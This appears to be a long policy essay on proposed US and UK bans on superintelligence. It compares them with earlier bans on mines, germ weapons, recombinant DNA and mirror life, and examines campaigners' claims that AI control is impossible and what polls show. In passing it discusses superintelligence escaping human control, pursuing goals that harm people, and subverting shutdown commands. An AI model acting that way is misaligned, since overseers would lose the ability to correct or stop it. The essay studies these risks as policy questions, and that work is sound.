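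The American definition has been criticised from the other side. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This objection has some force. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which describes today's best models fairly well. The bill they introduced is narrower, covering only systems that surpass people in most fields. But in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar says existing models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful to control. Taken literally, his statement calls for banning models people use now.

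### Grounds that don't match the exits

The 2025 statement and MIRI's treaty both treat superintelligence as too dangerous for now, so it makes sense that both would end the ban if that changed. The statement also requires strong public support, which has nothing to do with whether control is possible, so the ban could continue after scientists had solved the control problem. Yampolskiy could support the statement without giving up his view, because if he is right, no honest scientific consensus on safety will ever form and the conditional ban will never end.

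The two bills are stricter than their stated grounds require. Yampolskiy has appeared as a witness before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, but Sobel's argument is about today's methods, so it is much closer to MIRI's. It supports a ban until better methods exist, yet the draft behind his bill has no provision for lifting the ban. The draft does put time limits on a lesser power. A minister who orders a company to stop a particular activity in an emergency must review the order within six months and give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A similar review of the ban itself, for example every ten years, would fit Sobel's argument better.

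The American sponsors know how to set conditions for ending a restriction. Their separate pause on advanced AI would end once the new department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. That is a weak condition for systems that might be dangerous, because the department could meet it without anyone having learned how to control them. Sanders set a firmer condition in the moratorium on new AI data centres he proposed in March 2026. It would last until Congress passed safety legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

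## Earlier bans on technologies judged uncontrollable

Governments and scientists have restricted several technologies because they doubted that anyone could control them. None is much like superintelligence, but these cases show how much evidence people wanted before accepting a ban and how well the bans worked.

### Mines that drift away

Russia and Japan laid contact mines off the Chinese coast during their war of 1904–05. Some drifted loose, and because a contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, nobody could control which ships they hit. China told a peace conference at The Hague in 1907 that the loose mines had killed five or six hundred of its people, many of them in fishing boats and coastal trading vessels.

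Britain had wanted to ban unanchored mines completely, but other naval powers disagreed. The conference instead adopted Hague Convention VIII. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

According to the convention's preamble, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the rules were to apply until states could agree on better ones. The members promised to reopen the question before the convention's initial seven-year term ended. The First World War began before they did so, and the navies laid more than 200,000 mines.

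*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, says the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. It was binding only if every country in the war had joined, and Russia, for example, never did. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship's magnetism or sound without touching it. The article concludes that the treaty still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice drew on the treaty's principles when it ruled against the United States for mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping.

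### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, has a much broader rule. Article 51(4), as reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires. An army might release a contagious germ precisely inside an enemy barracks, but it couldn't stop the soldiers from infecting the nearby town.

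Under the rule, a shell can scatter its fragments unpredictably and still be lawful if the damage stays within acceptable limits. A commander doesn't have to predict everything a weapon will do. This standard is much lower than Yampolskiy's and more useful, because it concerns only the effects that matter.

The diplomats who wrote Article 51 of Protocol I had centuries of experience of what weapons do to civilians, but they didn't list the weapons that fail the test, so each state has to judge its own. *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts 169 states that had accepted Protocol I by April 2010. A state can withdraw, but the ICRC considers this part of the Protocol customary law, which would still bind that state.

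Nuclear weapons show how little a general rule can achieve against a weapon that powerful states value. It is hard to see how anyone could limit the effects of a large nuclear attack on a city, but Britain and France joined the Protocol on the understanding that its new rules didn't cover nuclear weapons, and the United States never ratified it. Article 51 also covers only attacks, so it doesn't stop a state from building or storing a weapon. A rule with that limit wouldn't help against a superintelligence that became dangerous as soon as somebody switched it on.

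### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession of germ weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The treaty has no end date, and no clause would end the ban if somebody invented a controllable germ weapon. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

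The treaty followed President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up germ weapons, which he said had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He made the decision after a review of the country's chemical and biological weapons that took more than six months. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had recommended that the review begin immediately, according to the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of declassified papers.

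But uncontrollability was only one of his reasons. The review had also found that germ weapons were poor for retaliation. They take days to make people ill, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Their unpredictability was also part of the military case against them, since a general can't plan an advance around an epidemic that may spread in the wrong direction. The treaty's preamble adds the moral reason that using germ weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

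Nixon's decisions about other weapons help separate these reasons. Many people found poison gas just as repugnant as disease, but he gave up only its first use and kept a stockpile, so revulsion wasn't enough. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins don't reproduce or spread from one victim to another, yet the treaty bans them too, so a weapon didn't have to be uncontrollable to be included. Uncontrollability probably contributed to the ban mainly by making germ weapons less useful and so easier to give up.

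The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. The convention has no routine inspections, so other countries suspected violations but couldn't check.

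The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that governments may build things they can't control. It produced smallpox and plague, which both spread from person to person. Soviet planners may have thought that distance and vaccines would protect their own side. A government could be equally confident that it could control a superintelligence, no matter how many scientists disagreed.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

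The proposal closest to a ban on uncontrollable AI concerns autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human intervention. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It proposed limiting where, when and against what an army could use other autonomous weapons, and requiring that people supervise them and be able to switch them off.

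Understanding, prediction and explanation are close to the abilities Yampolskiy thinks people need to control a superintelligence. But he wants complete accuracy, while "sufficiently" would allow a weapon that people understand well enough for the job. The proposal is based on how these weapons work, not on a claim that every autonomous weapon must be unpredictable. A person who launches one may not know which target it will strike, or when.

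States have so far agreed to much less. They have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. That largely applies the 1977 rule to a new kind of weapon. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' final text in September dropped its references to predictability, reliability and explainability after the United States, Russia and others pressed for changes.

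At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, member states gave themselves two years to work on an agreement, but not a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them.

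The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. Three days after the meeting ended, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the fighting of wars beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Few governments would openly disagree with that principle, but getting the countries with the most advanced weapons to accept a rule that enforces it has been much harder.

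### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes halted risky research before governments acted. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

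In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that the danger was possible but had not been observed. Researchers appear to have complied, though nobody was inspecting their laboratories.

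About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They proposed four levels of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also wanted biological containment, the use of microbes that can't survive outside the laboratory. One team soon bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it wouldn't find in a human gut. The conference still advised against a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous germs.

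The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1979. By the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments. Researchers had learned that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in people. They had also put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less easily than the virus itself did.

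The pause worked well as a conditional ban. The people who asked for it said what would end it, gathered evidence and changed their minds. But they were also the people who wanted to do the experiments, and biotechnology companies were forming while the rules relaxed, so evidence may not have been the only influence on them. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove the early fears were silly. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ weapons programme, has described how the programme used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

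### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 were much less hopeful about containment. Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should unless convincing evidence appears that it would be safe.

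They thought a mirror bacterium might get past human, animal and plant immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. For the same reason, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could still find food, because some common nutrients have no handedness.

The Asilomar approach would be to build a mirror bacterium that can't live outside the laboratory. Adamala and her colleagues doubted that this would be reliable enough. The bacterium might evolve around the restriction, or somebody might make a mistake or remove the restriction on purpose. Once one laboratory had built a restricted version, another could much more easily build an unrestricted one. New drugs or mirror viruses might help some patients, but the group didn't expect them to save whole ecosystems.

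This reasoning is unusually close to the case against superintelligence, because it relies on theory about something that doesn't exist, and the first serious accident might be irreversible. The science behind it is better, because biologists know a lot about how immune systems recognise bacteria, but they still can't be sure. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site KZ24, reports that British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

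Adamala had been one of the leaders of a major American project on mirror cells and gave up that goal. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says the resulting moratorium has held, and gives five reasons:

- researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm
- no commercial money had gone into it
- the field was small enough to coordinate
- no government had staked its position on being first
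- the pioneers were willing to stop

AI today meets hardly any of these conditions. But one success can't show that all five are necessary, as Mint suggests. The 1974 pause held even though scientists only suspected a danger and many expected to contain it. The mirror-life moratorium has also been easy to keep so far, because nobody can make mirror life yet. KZ24 reports a World Health Organization estimate that the technology is at least about ten years away.

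Institutions have mostly issued warnings, so restraint on mirror cells is still largely voluntary. According to KZ24, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could be catastrophic, and specialists discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore in September. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments hadn't yet set out policy responses. Scientists generally want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

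### Making people pay for the danger

Civil law has a category for activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English court made a mill owner pay after his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, even though he himself hadn't been careless. American courts developed a similar rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines these as activities that aren't in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

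The court usually lets the activity continue but applies strict liability, which means that whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose a quarry blasts carefully but still does $200,000 of damage to nearby houses in an average year. The owner will pay the neighbours and continue if blasting earns $1 million a year, but will stop or move somewhere emptier if it earns only $150,000. The court therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether the quarry is worth having.

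This is a sensible way to deal with a quarry, but it works much less well when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or be sued. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. That might make companies more careful, as long as smaller accidents happen before a catastrophic one.

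Legally, it isn't enough to ban an activity that it remains dangerous despite reasonable care. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence on that ground also has to show that paying for the damage afterwards wouldn't work, and the risk of extinction is a very strong reason to think it wouldn't.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who judged it uncontrollable, and why | What the rule restricts | Exit | Did it hold? |
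|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Governments, after drifting mines had sunk ships | Unanchored contact mines that stay live for over an hour | Mines that disarm themselves are legal; members were to review the rules | Poorly in war, but it shaped later law |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Governments, from experience of war | Attacks whose effects nobody can limit | None beyond withdrawal | Partly; nuclear powers reject its use against their main weapons |
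| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nixon, after a review; moral and military reasons also counted | Having germs or toxins as weapons | None beyond withdrawal | Most members seem to have complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| ICRC proposal, 2021 | The ICRC, from how autonomous weapons choose targets | Autonomous weapons that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Predictable weapons could be legal, within limits | Not yet law |
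| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading researchers, who suspected a hazard | Two kinds of experiment | Better evidence or containment | Yes, until they replaced it with safety rules |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Adamala and colleagues, from biological theory | Creating mirror organisms | Convincing evidence of safety | So far, though nobody can make one yet |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Courts, from the risk that remains despite care | Nothing, but whoever causes harm must pay | Not needed | Works if the damage is small enough to pay for |

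None of these restrictions rested on a proof that control was impossible. The Hague delegates thought engineers could make a drifting mine safe, and told navies to do so. Nixon said "potentially uncontrollable", and Adamala and her colleagues left room for evidence that they were wrong. People accepted a ban when the danger looked serious and they had little to gain from taking the risk. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can therefore cite these restrictions as precedents for acting without such a proof.

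Superintelligence would be harder to define than most of these technologies. An inspector can see whether a mine has an anchor, and a chemist can tell a molecule from its mirror image. Even so, the Hague definition did not cover mines that navies invented later. Superintelligence is a level of ability that developers might reach gradually, and they might learn they had reached it only by testing a finished system. Which systems the current bills would cover depends heavily on where lawmakers draw the line.

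Work on superintelligence might be easier to detect than work on germ weapons, at least for now. A factory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme for nearly twenty years. Inspectors could look for the chips used to train an AI system, as long as training still takes thousands of them. But somebody could copy a finished system onto ordinary storage drives.

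A ban on superintelligence would face much greater commercial pressure than these earlier bans did. Nobody was making money from drifting mines, and no company depended on selling mirror bacteria. Recombinant DNA did have obvious commercial promise, and it is the case where scientists continued the research and relaxed the limits within a few years. AI companies already sell the systems they hope to develop into superintelligence, so a ban would threaten their plans and their investors' money.

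Most of the other bans could fail without ending the world, which may be their biggest difference from a ban on superintelligence. Navies can sweep up mines. The Biological Weapons Convention survived two decades of Soviet cheating partly because the Soviet Union never used its stockpile in a major war. Mirror life is the closest comparison, since a mirror bacterium that spread through the soil might be impossible to remove. A ban on superintelligence might likewise have to work every time, which no weapons treaty has done.

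## Does claiming impossibility help or hurt the case for a ban?

As the earlier bans show, campaigners against superintelligence don't strictly need a proof that control is impossible. Claiming that it is impossible might persuade more people, or it might give opponents something easy to attack.

### What the campaigns say

Stop AI, a protest group that barricades the entrances of AI companies, takes the most extreme position. In its proposal to governments, it argues that it is "impossible to have experimental evidence showing AGI/ASI will stay safe forever", and concludes that nobody should ever build it. No experiment could show that any technology will stay safe forever, so the lack of such evidence is no reason to think control is impossible. Stop AI also wants a new US agency to protect people from AI, and says the agency's members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible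 to solve".

The larger campaigns do not claim that superintelligence is impossible to control. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that governments should prohibit superintelligence because "there is no technical solution in sight". The Future of Life Institute wants development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. PauseAI asks for a pause until people know how to build such systems safely.

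MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares limit their warning to modern methods. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that anyone who wants the benefits of superintelligence has to find a way to build it without killing everyone. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one reason for a treaty is to allow time to develop safe AI, which would be an odd reason if safe superintelligence were impossible.

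People can support the same campaign for incompatible reasons. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could not understand or control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that can't harm people, so that humanity can advance safely towards superintelligence. Stuart Russell says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban".

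ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* has a similar mixture. It includes Yampolskiy's view that "we cannot control what lies beyond our comprehension" and, on the same page, Anthony Aguirre's milder view that anyone who builds superintelligence would need to ensure that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public.

Some of the wording has changed over time. The Future of Life Institute called for a temporary pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. By September 2026, Miotti was describing superintelligence as AI "which no human can control". This is a stronger claim than saying no solution is in sight, and it makes the lack of control sound like part of the definition.

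Ellen's wording has become stronger in some ways and more cautious in others. In *The control problem* (2023), he allowed that "this problem could turn out solvable", though extremely hard. On his forum profile, under the name Remmelt, he recommends that post as an explanation of "why AGI could not be controlled enough to stay safe". In the comments under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, he explains that he stopped calling Landry's argument a "proof" because readers took the word to mean a mathematical one, and now calls it "formal reasoning".

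### "We will solve it as we go"

In Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses the impossibility claim to answer AI companies, which often say they will deal with safety problems as they come up. He argues that if every solution will have holes, efforts to make AI safer encourage reckless development, because people assume that somebody will find a real solution in time.

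Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety work, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", and that solutions are either good enough or not. Even Yampolskiy, whose paper Hunt relies on, disagreed with Hunt about how much safety research could help. Yampolskiy guessed it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, while Hunt thought it was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

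He was joking, but campaigners who quote him may have trouble explaining that 2%. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy and Hunt say the control problem can be shown to have no solution. A journalist could reasonably ask why Yampolskiy gives any chance at all to something he thinks he has ruled out. Hunt's demand is also modest for someone with that view. He wants a worldwide pause on the most powerful models while people debate safety.

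The claim can also be used to argue that countries have nothing to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building something that could overpower every government's security forces. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can use the power of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Neither argument requires control to be impossible, but a government that believed it was impossible would have even less reason to race.

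The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China will gain an advantage. To remove that concern, campaigners would have to convince both governments that superintelligence is impossible to control, a claim that their own allies dispute.

### Pacing, pausing and stopping

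In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. They admitted that the danger is real but asked for much less than a ban. This was awkward for campaigners, because pacing could satisfy people who might otherwise have supported a ban. Campaigners who claim that control is impossible can easily reject pacing, because if they are right, extra time would be useless.

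Campaigners can refuse such an offer on other grounds too. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence and said that the industry probably needed to take "meaningfully different actions", Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate a deal with China, so that society has time to adapt and decide what to do next. He objects that the offer is vague and leaves the companies in charge, which would still be a good objection if somebody solved the control problem.

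### How the claim can backfire

Claiming that extinction is nearly certain can make allies qualify their support. One commenter on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* admires the protesters but wishes they wouldn't tie the group to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. The commenter expects that even natural supporters in PauseAI will have to say they broadly agree with Stop AI but not with that claim.

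The discussion also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who read some of Landry's work and said that scientists would probably consider it "crankery". Ellen replies that Christiano misread the conclusion and dismissed the whole project after a quick look, and that people should check the premises and the logic instead of relying on an insider's authority. That's fair, but Ellen also appeals to authority when he asks why Anders Sandberg would be working with Landry if Landry were a crank.

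Ellen compares the situation to the CAP theorem, a result in computer science. Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts in London and Tokyo, and the connection between them breaks. The bank can refuse withdrawals until the connection is repaired, or allow them and risk the two copies no longer matching. No design avoids this choice. Ellen says computer scientists argued about this for a while, then accepted it and began building systems that fail in the least bad way.

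This impossibility result changed what engineers do, but they had a published proof that other experts could check. Stop AI is asking the public to accept its claim of impossibility before such a proof exists. If somebody finds a flaw in Landry's argument, opponents can say the case for a ban has failed, even though most of that case doesn't depend on his argument.

In the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, LeCun gave three parallel arguments for his conclusion, while Yampolskiy relied on a single nested one. A listener who rejects one of LeCun's arguments could still be persuaded by another, but rejecting a necessary step in Yampolskiy's leaves the listener with no other argument for his conclusion.

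The more modest claim, that nobody will solve the control problem in time, is also logically safer. If the problem can never be solved, it won't be solved in time, so the modest claim is at least as likely as the impossibility claim and may be much more likely. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that control is impossible and a 70% chance that nobody will learn how to do it before superintelligence arrives. Campaigners for a ban that Parliament or Congress might pass this year lose very little by defending the more likely claim.

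### Allies who do safety research

Hunt argues that alignment researchers' work is making things worse, though many of them also want companies to stop. Stop AI's test for regulators would exclude Bengio, who hopes to advance safely towards superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who thinks people could align a superintelligence if they had a good enough textbook. On a strict reading, it might also exclude Yampolskiy because of his 2%.

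Stop AI wants the test because it thinks officials who don't believe control is impossible won't do what is needed to ban AGI permanently. A regulator who hopes for a solution might be too quick to accept a bad one. But an agency that hires only people who have already made up their minds would be poor at judging new evidence, and companies would have an easy reason to ignore it. Requiring a vote of Congress to lift the ban would guard against gullible officials without testing what they believe.

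People who disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled seem able to stay allied when the statement they sign leaves that question open. Bengio and Fry could both sign the Future of Life Institute's statement because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition without taking a position on whether they can ever be met.

### Could it make people give up?

Campaigners have reason to worry that the impossibility claim encourages people to give up on international policy too early. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics of a global pause that doing so is "a loser attitude". People who often hear that nobody can control AI may start to think that nobody can control the companies building it either. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press after mentioning *The Terminator*, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

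Many Americans already expect superhuman AI to be built, whether or not they want it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 67% expected somebody to develop it, while only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

Stop AI draws the opposite lesson from impossibility. It thinks that because nobody can control AGI, people have to stop the companies trying to build it, and that they could succeed if 3.5% of the population (about 12 million people in the United States) joined peaceful protests. That figure comes from research on movements that overthrew governments, so it may not apply to a campaign for a law about AI. Still, the group shows that people can believe control is impossible without feeling helpless. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

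### What would satisfy you?

Another commenter on Stop AI's press release objects that "you can't prove it, therefore I'm right" is a weak argument. Ellen answers such complaints by saying that critics can try to refute his argument by attacking its premises. That answer works in an academic debate, but it doesn't give an AI company a test that its product could pass.

A company can correctly say that no evidence would ever satisfy the people who wrote Stop AI's proposal. A conditional demand, such as the Future of Life Institute's statement, avoids this problem. A company that objects to that statement has to explain why it shouldn't need to show that its product is safe before building it.

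### An exchange in Persuasion

Miotti's June article drew a long reply in Persuasion from a critic whose experience with computers goes back almost to the first programming languages. The critic wants government standards for AI but thinks the fear of superintelligence rests on three mistakes:

- Intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it makes no sense to say that machines will soon have more of it than people.
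- Programs that write better programs have existed for decades, and such improvement eventually levels off.
- It is preposterous to expect AI to develop its own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

The first two objections are weak. An AI that was better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could be dangerous without scoring high on any single scale. Even if improvement levels off, it might do so far above human ability. The objection about goals is more serious, because nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. But in MIRI's version of the worry, an AI could be dangerous without hating people if they were in the way of its goals.

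None of these objections is about whether control is possible in principle. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, or that it would have goals of its own, has little reason to care whether anyone could control it. Claiming impossibility probably wouldn't have helped Miotti persuade this critic.

He would also have had to drop one of his better arguments, which only makes sense if a solution is possible. He says that even if a brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. A government could therefore want an international agreement even after somebody had solved the problem.

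### What the polls measured

Answers to American polls about banning or pausing advanced AI depend heavily on the choices offered. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI and then asked how it should be developed. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between pairs of policies. Data for Progress asked about the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico.

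| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
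| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A ban until research proves such AI safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |
| Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |

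The Bryson Gillette poll comes closest to separating "never" from "not yet". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two groups separately, but the Future of Life Institute's press release combines them. It says that 64% think superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe, although nearly half of that 64% said never. It also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to be counting everyone who didn't choose the fastest option. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% chose that option, but the other 95% include people who weren't sure.

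A person could answer "never" without thinking control is impossible, perhaps because they dislike the idea of machines replacing human judgment or distrust whoever would own them. In the same poll, people rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI. 66% called "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason, and 23% called it a bad one. Extinction also got 66% and concentration of power got 65%, so the warning about control did about as well as the others. It also described something that might happen, which people can worry about without believing that every possible design would fail.

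The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many voters choose a ban mainly because they dislike having no rules. In its questions about local data centres, 57% preferred a ban to data centres without AI rules, but only 38% preferred the same ban to data centres with safeguards. Support for banning superintelligence may fall in the same way if companies offer pacing and outside inspections as an alternative. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the other side, so the questions that made them choose between two options are probably a better guide.

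Data for Progress combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause in one question, and 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats expressed support. This result looks better for a permanent ban, but it doesn't show which of the two policies people supported. The question also didn't include safety standards as an alternative.

Other polls show that people are worried, which isn't the same as wanting a ban. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. The Associated Press and NORC found in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised its September findings by saying that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote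 Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that more than half of voters in a Bryson Gillette study opposed companies building superintelligence.

No published experiment appears to have compared "control is impossible" with "nobody has solved control yet" as arguments for a ban, so claims about which works better are guesses. Researchers could easily test this by giving each message to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone the same question about a ban. They would need about 1,600 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They should also show everyone a rebuttal from a respected scientist and ask again. The impossibility claim might do better at first but then lose more support, because a single expert with a plausible counterexample can damage it.

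### Why lawmakers say they want a ban

The politicians who proposed bans in 2026 mostly pointed to recent events and to warnings from people in the industry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Senator Sanders as arguing that if AI company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them advance it. His announcement also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. In November he cited Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. That estimate leaves a large chance of a good outcome, so it isn't a claim of impossibility. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who also wants a ban, asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted.

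In Britain, Miotti credits the engineer Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, warning that its developers think superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Three days later, more than 70 parliamentarians appealed for ControlAI's bill. Coxon's warning probably helped, but ControlAI had been preparing for this. Miotti wrote in June that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers were already warning about extinction, and Sanders announced his bill before Coxon resigned.

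If the case for a ban relies on incidents, a company can fix whatever went wrong and say that the danger has passed. The impossibility claim avoids this problem, but lawmakers could also reply that the next failure might be worse, without claiming that no fix will ever work. Sanders and Casar's proposal assumes that people can make at least some advanced AI systems easier to control. According to their early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced AI, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands.
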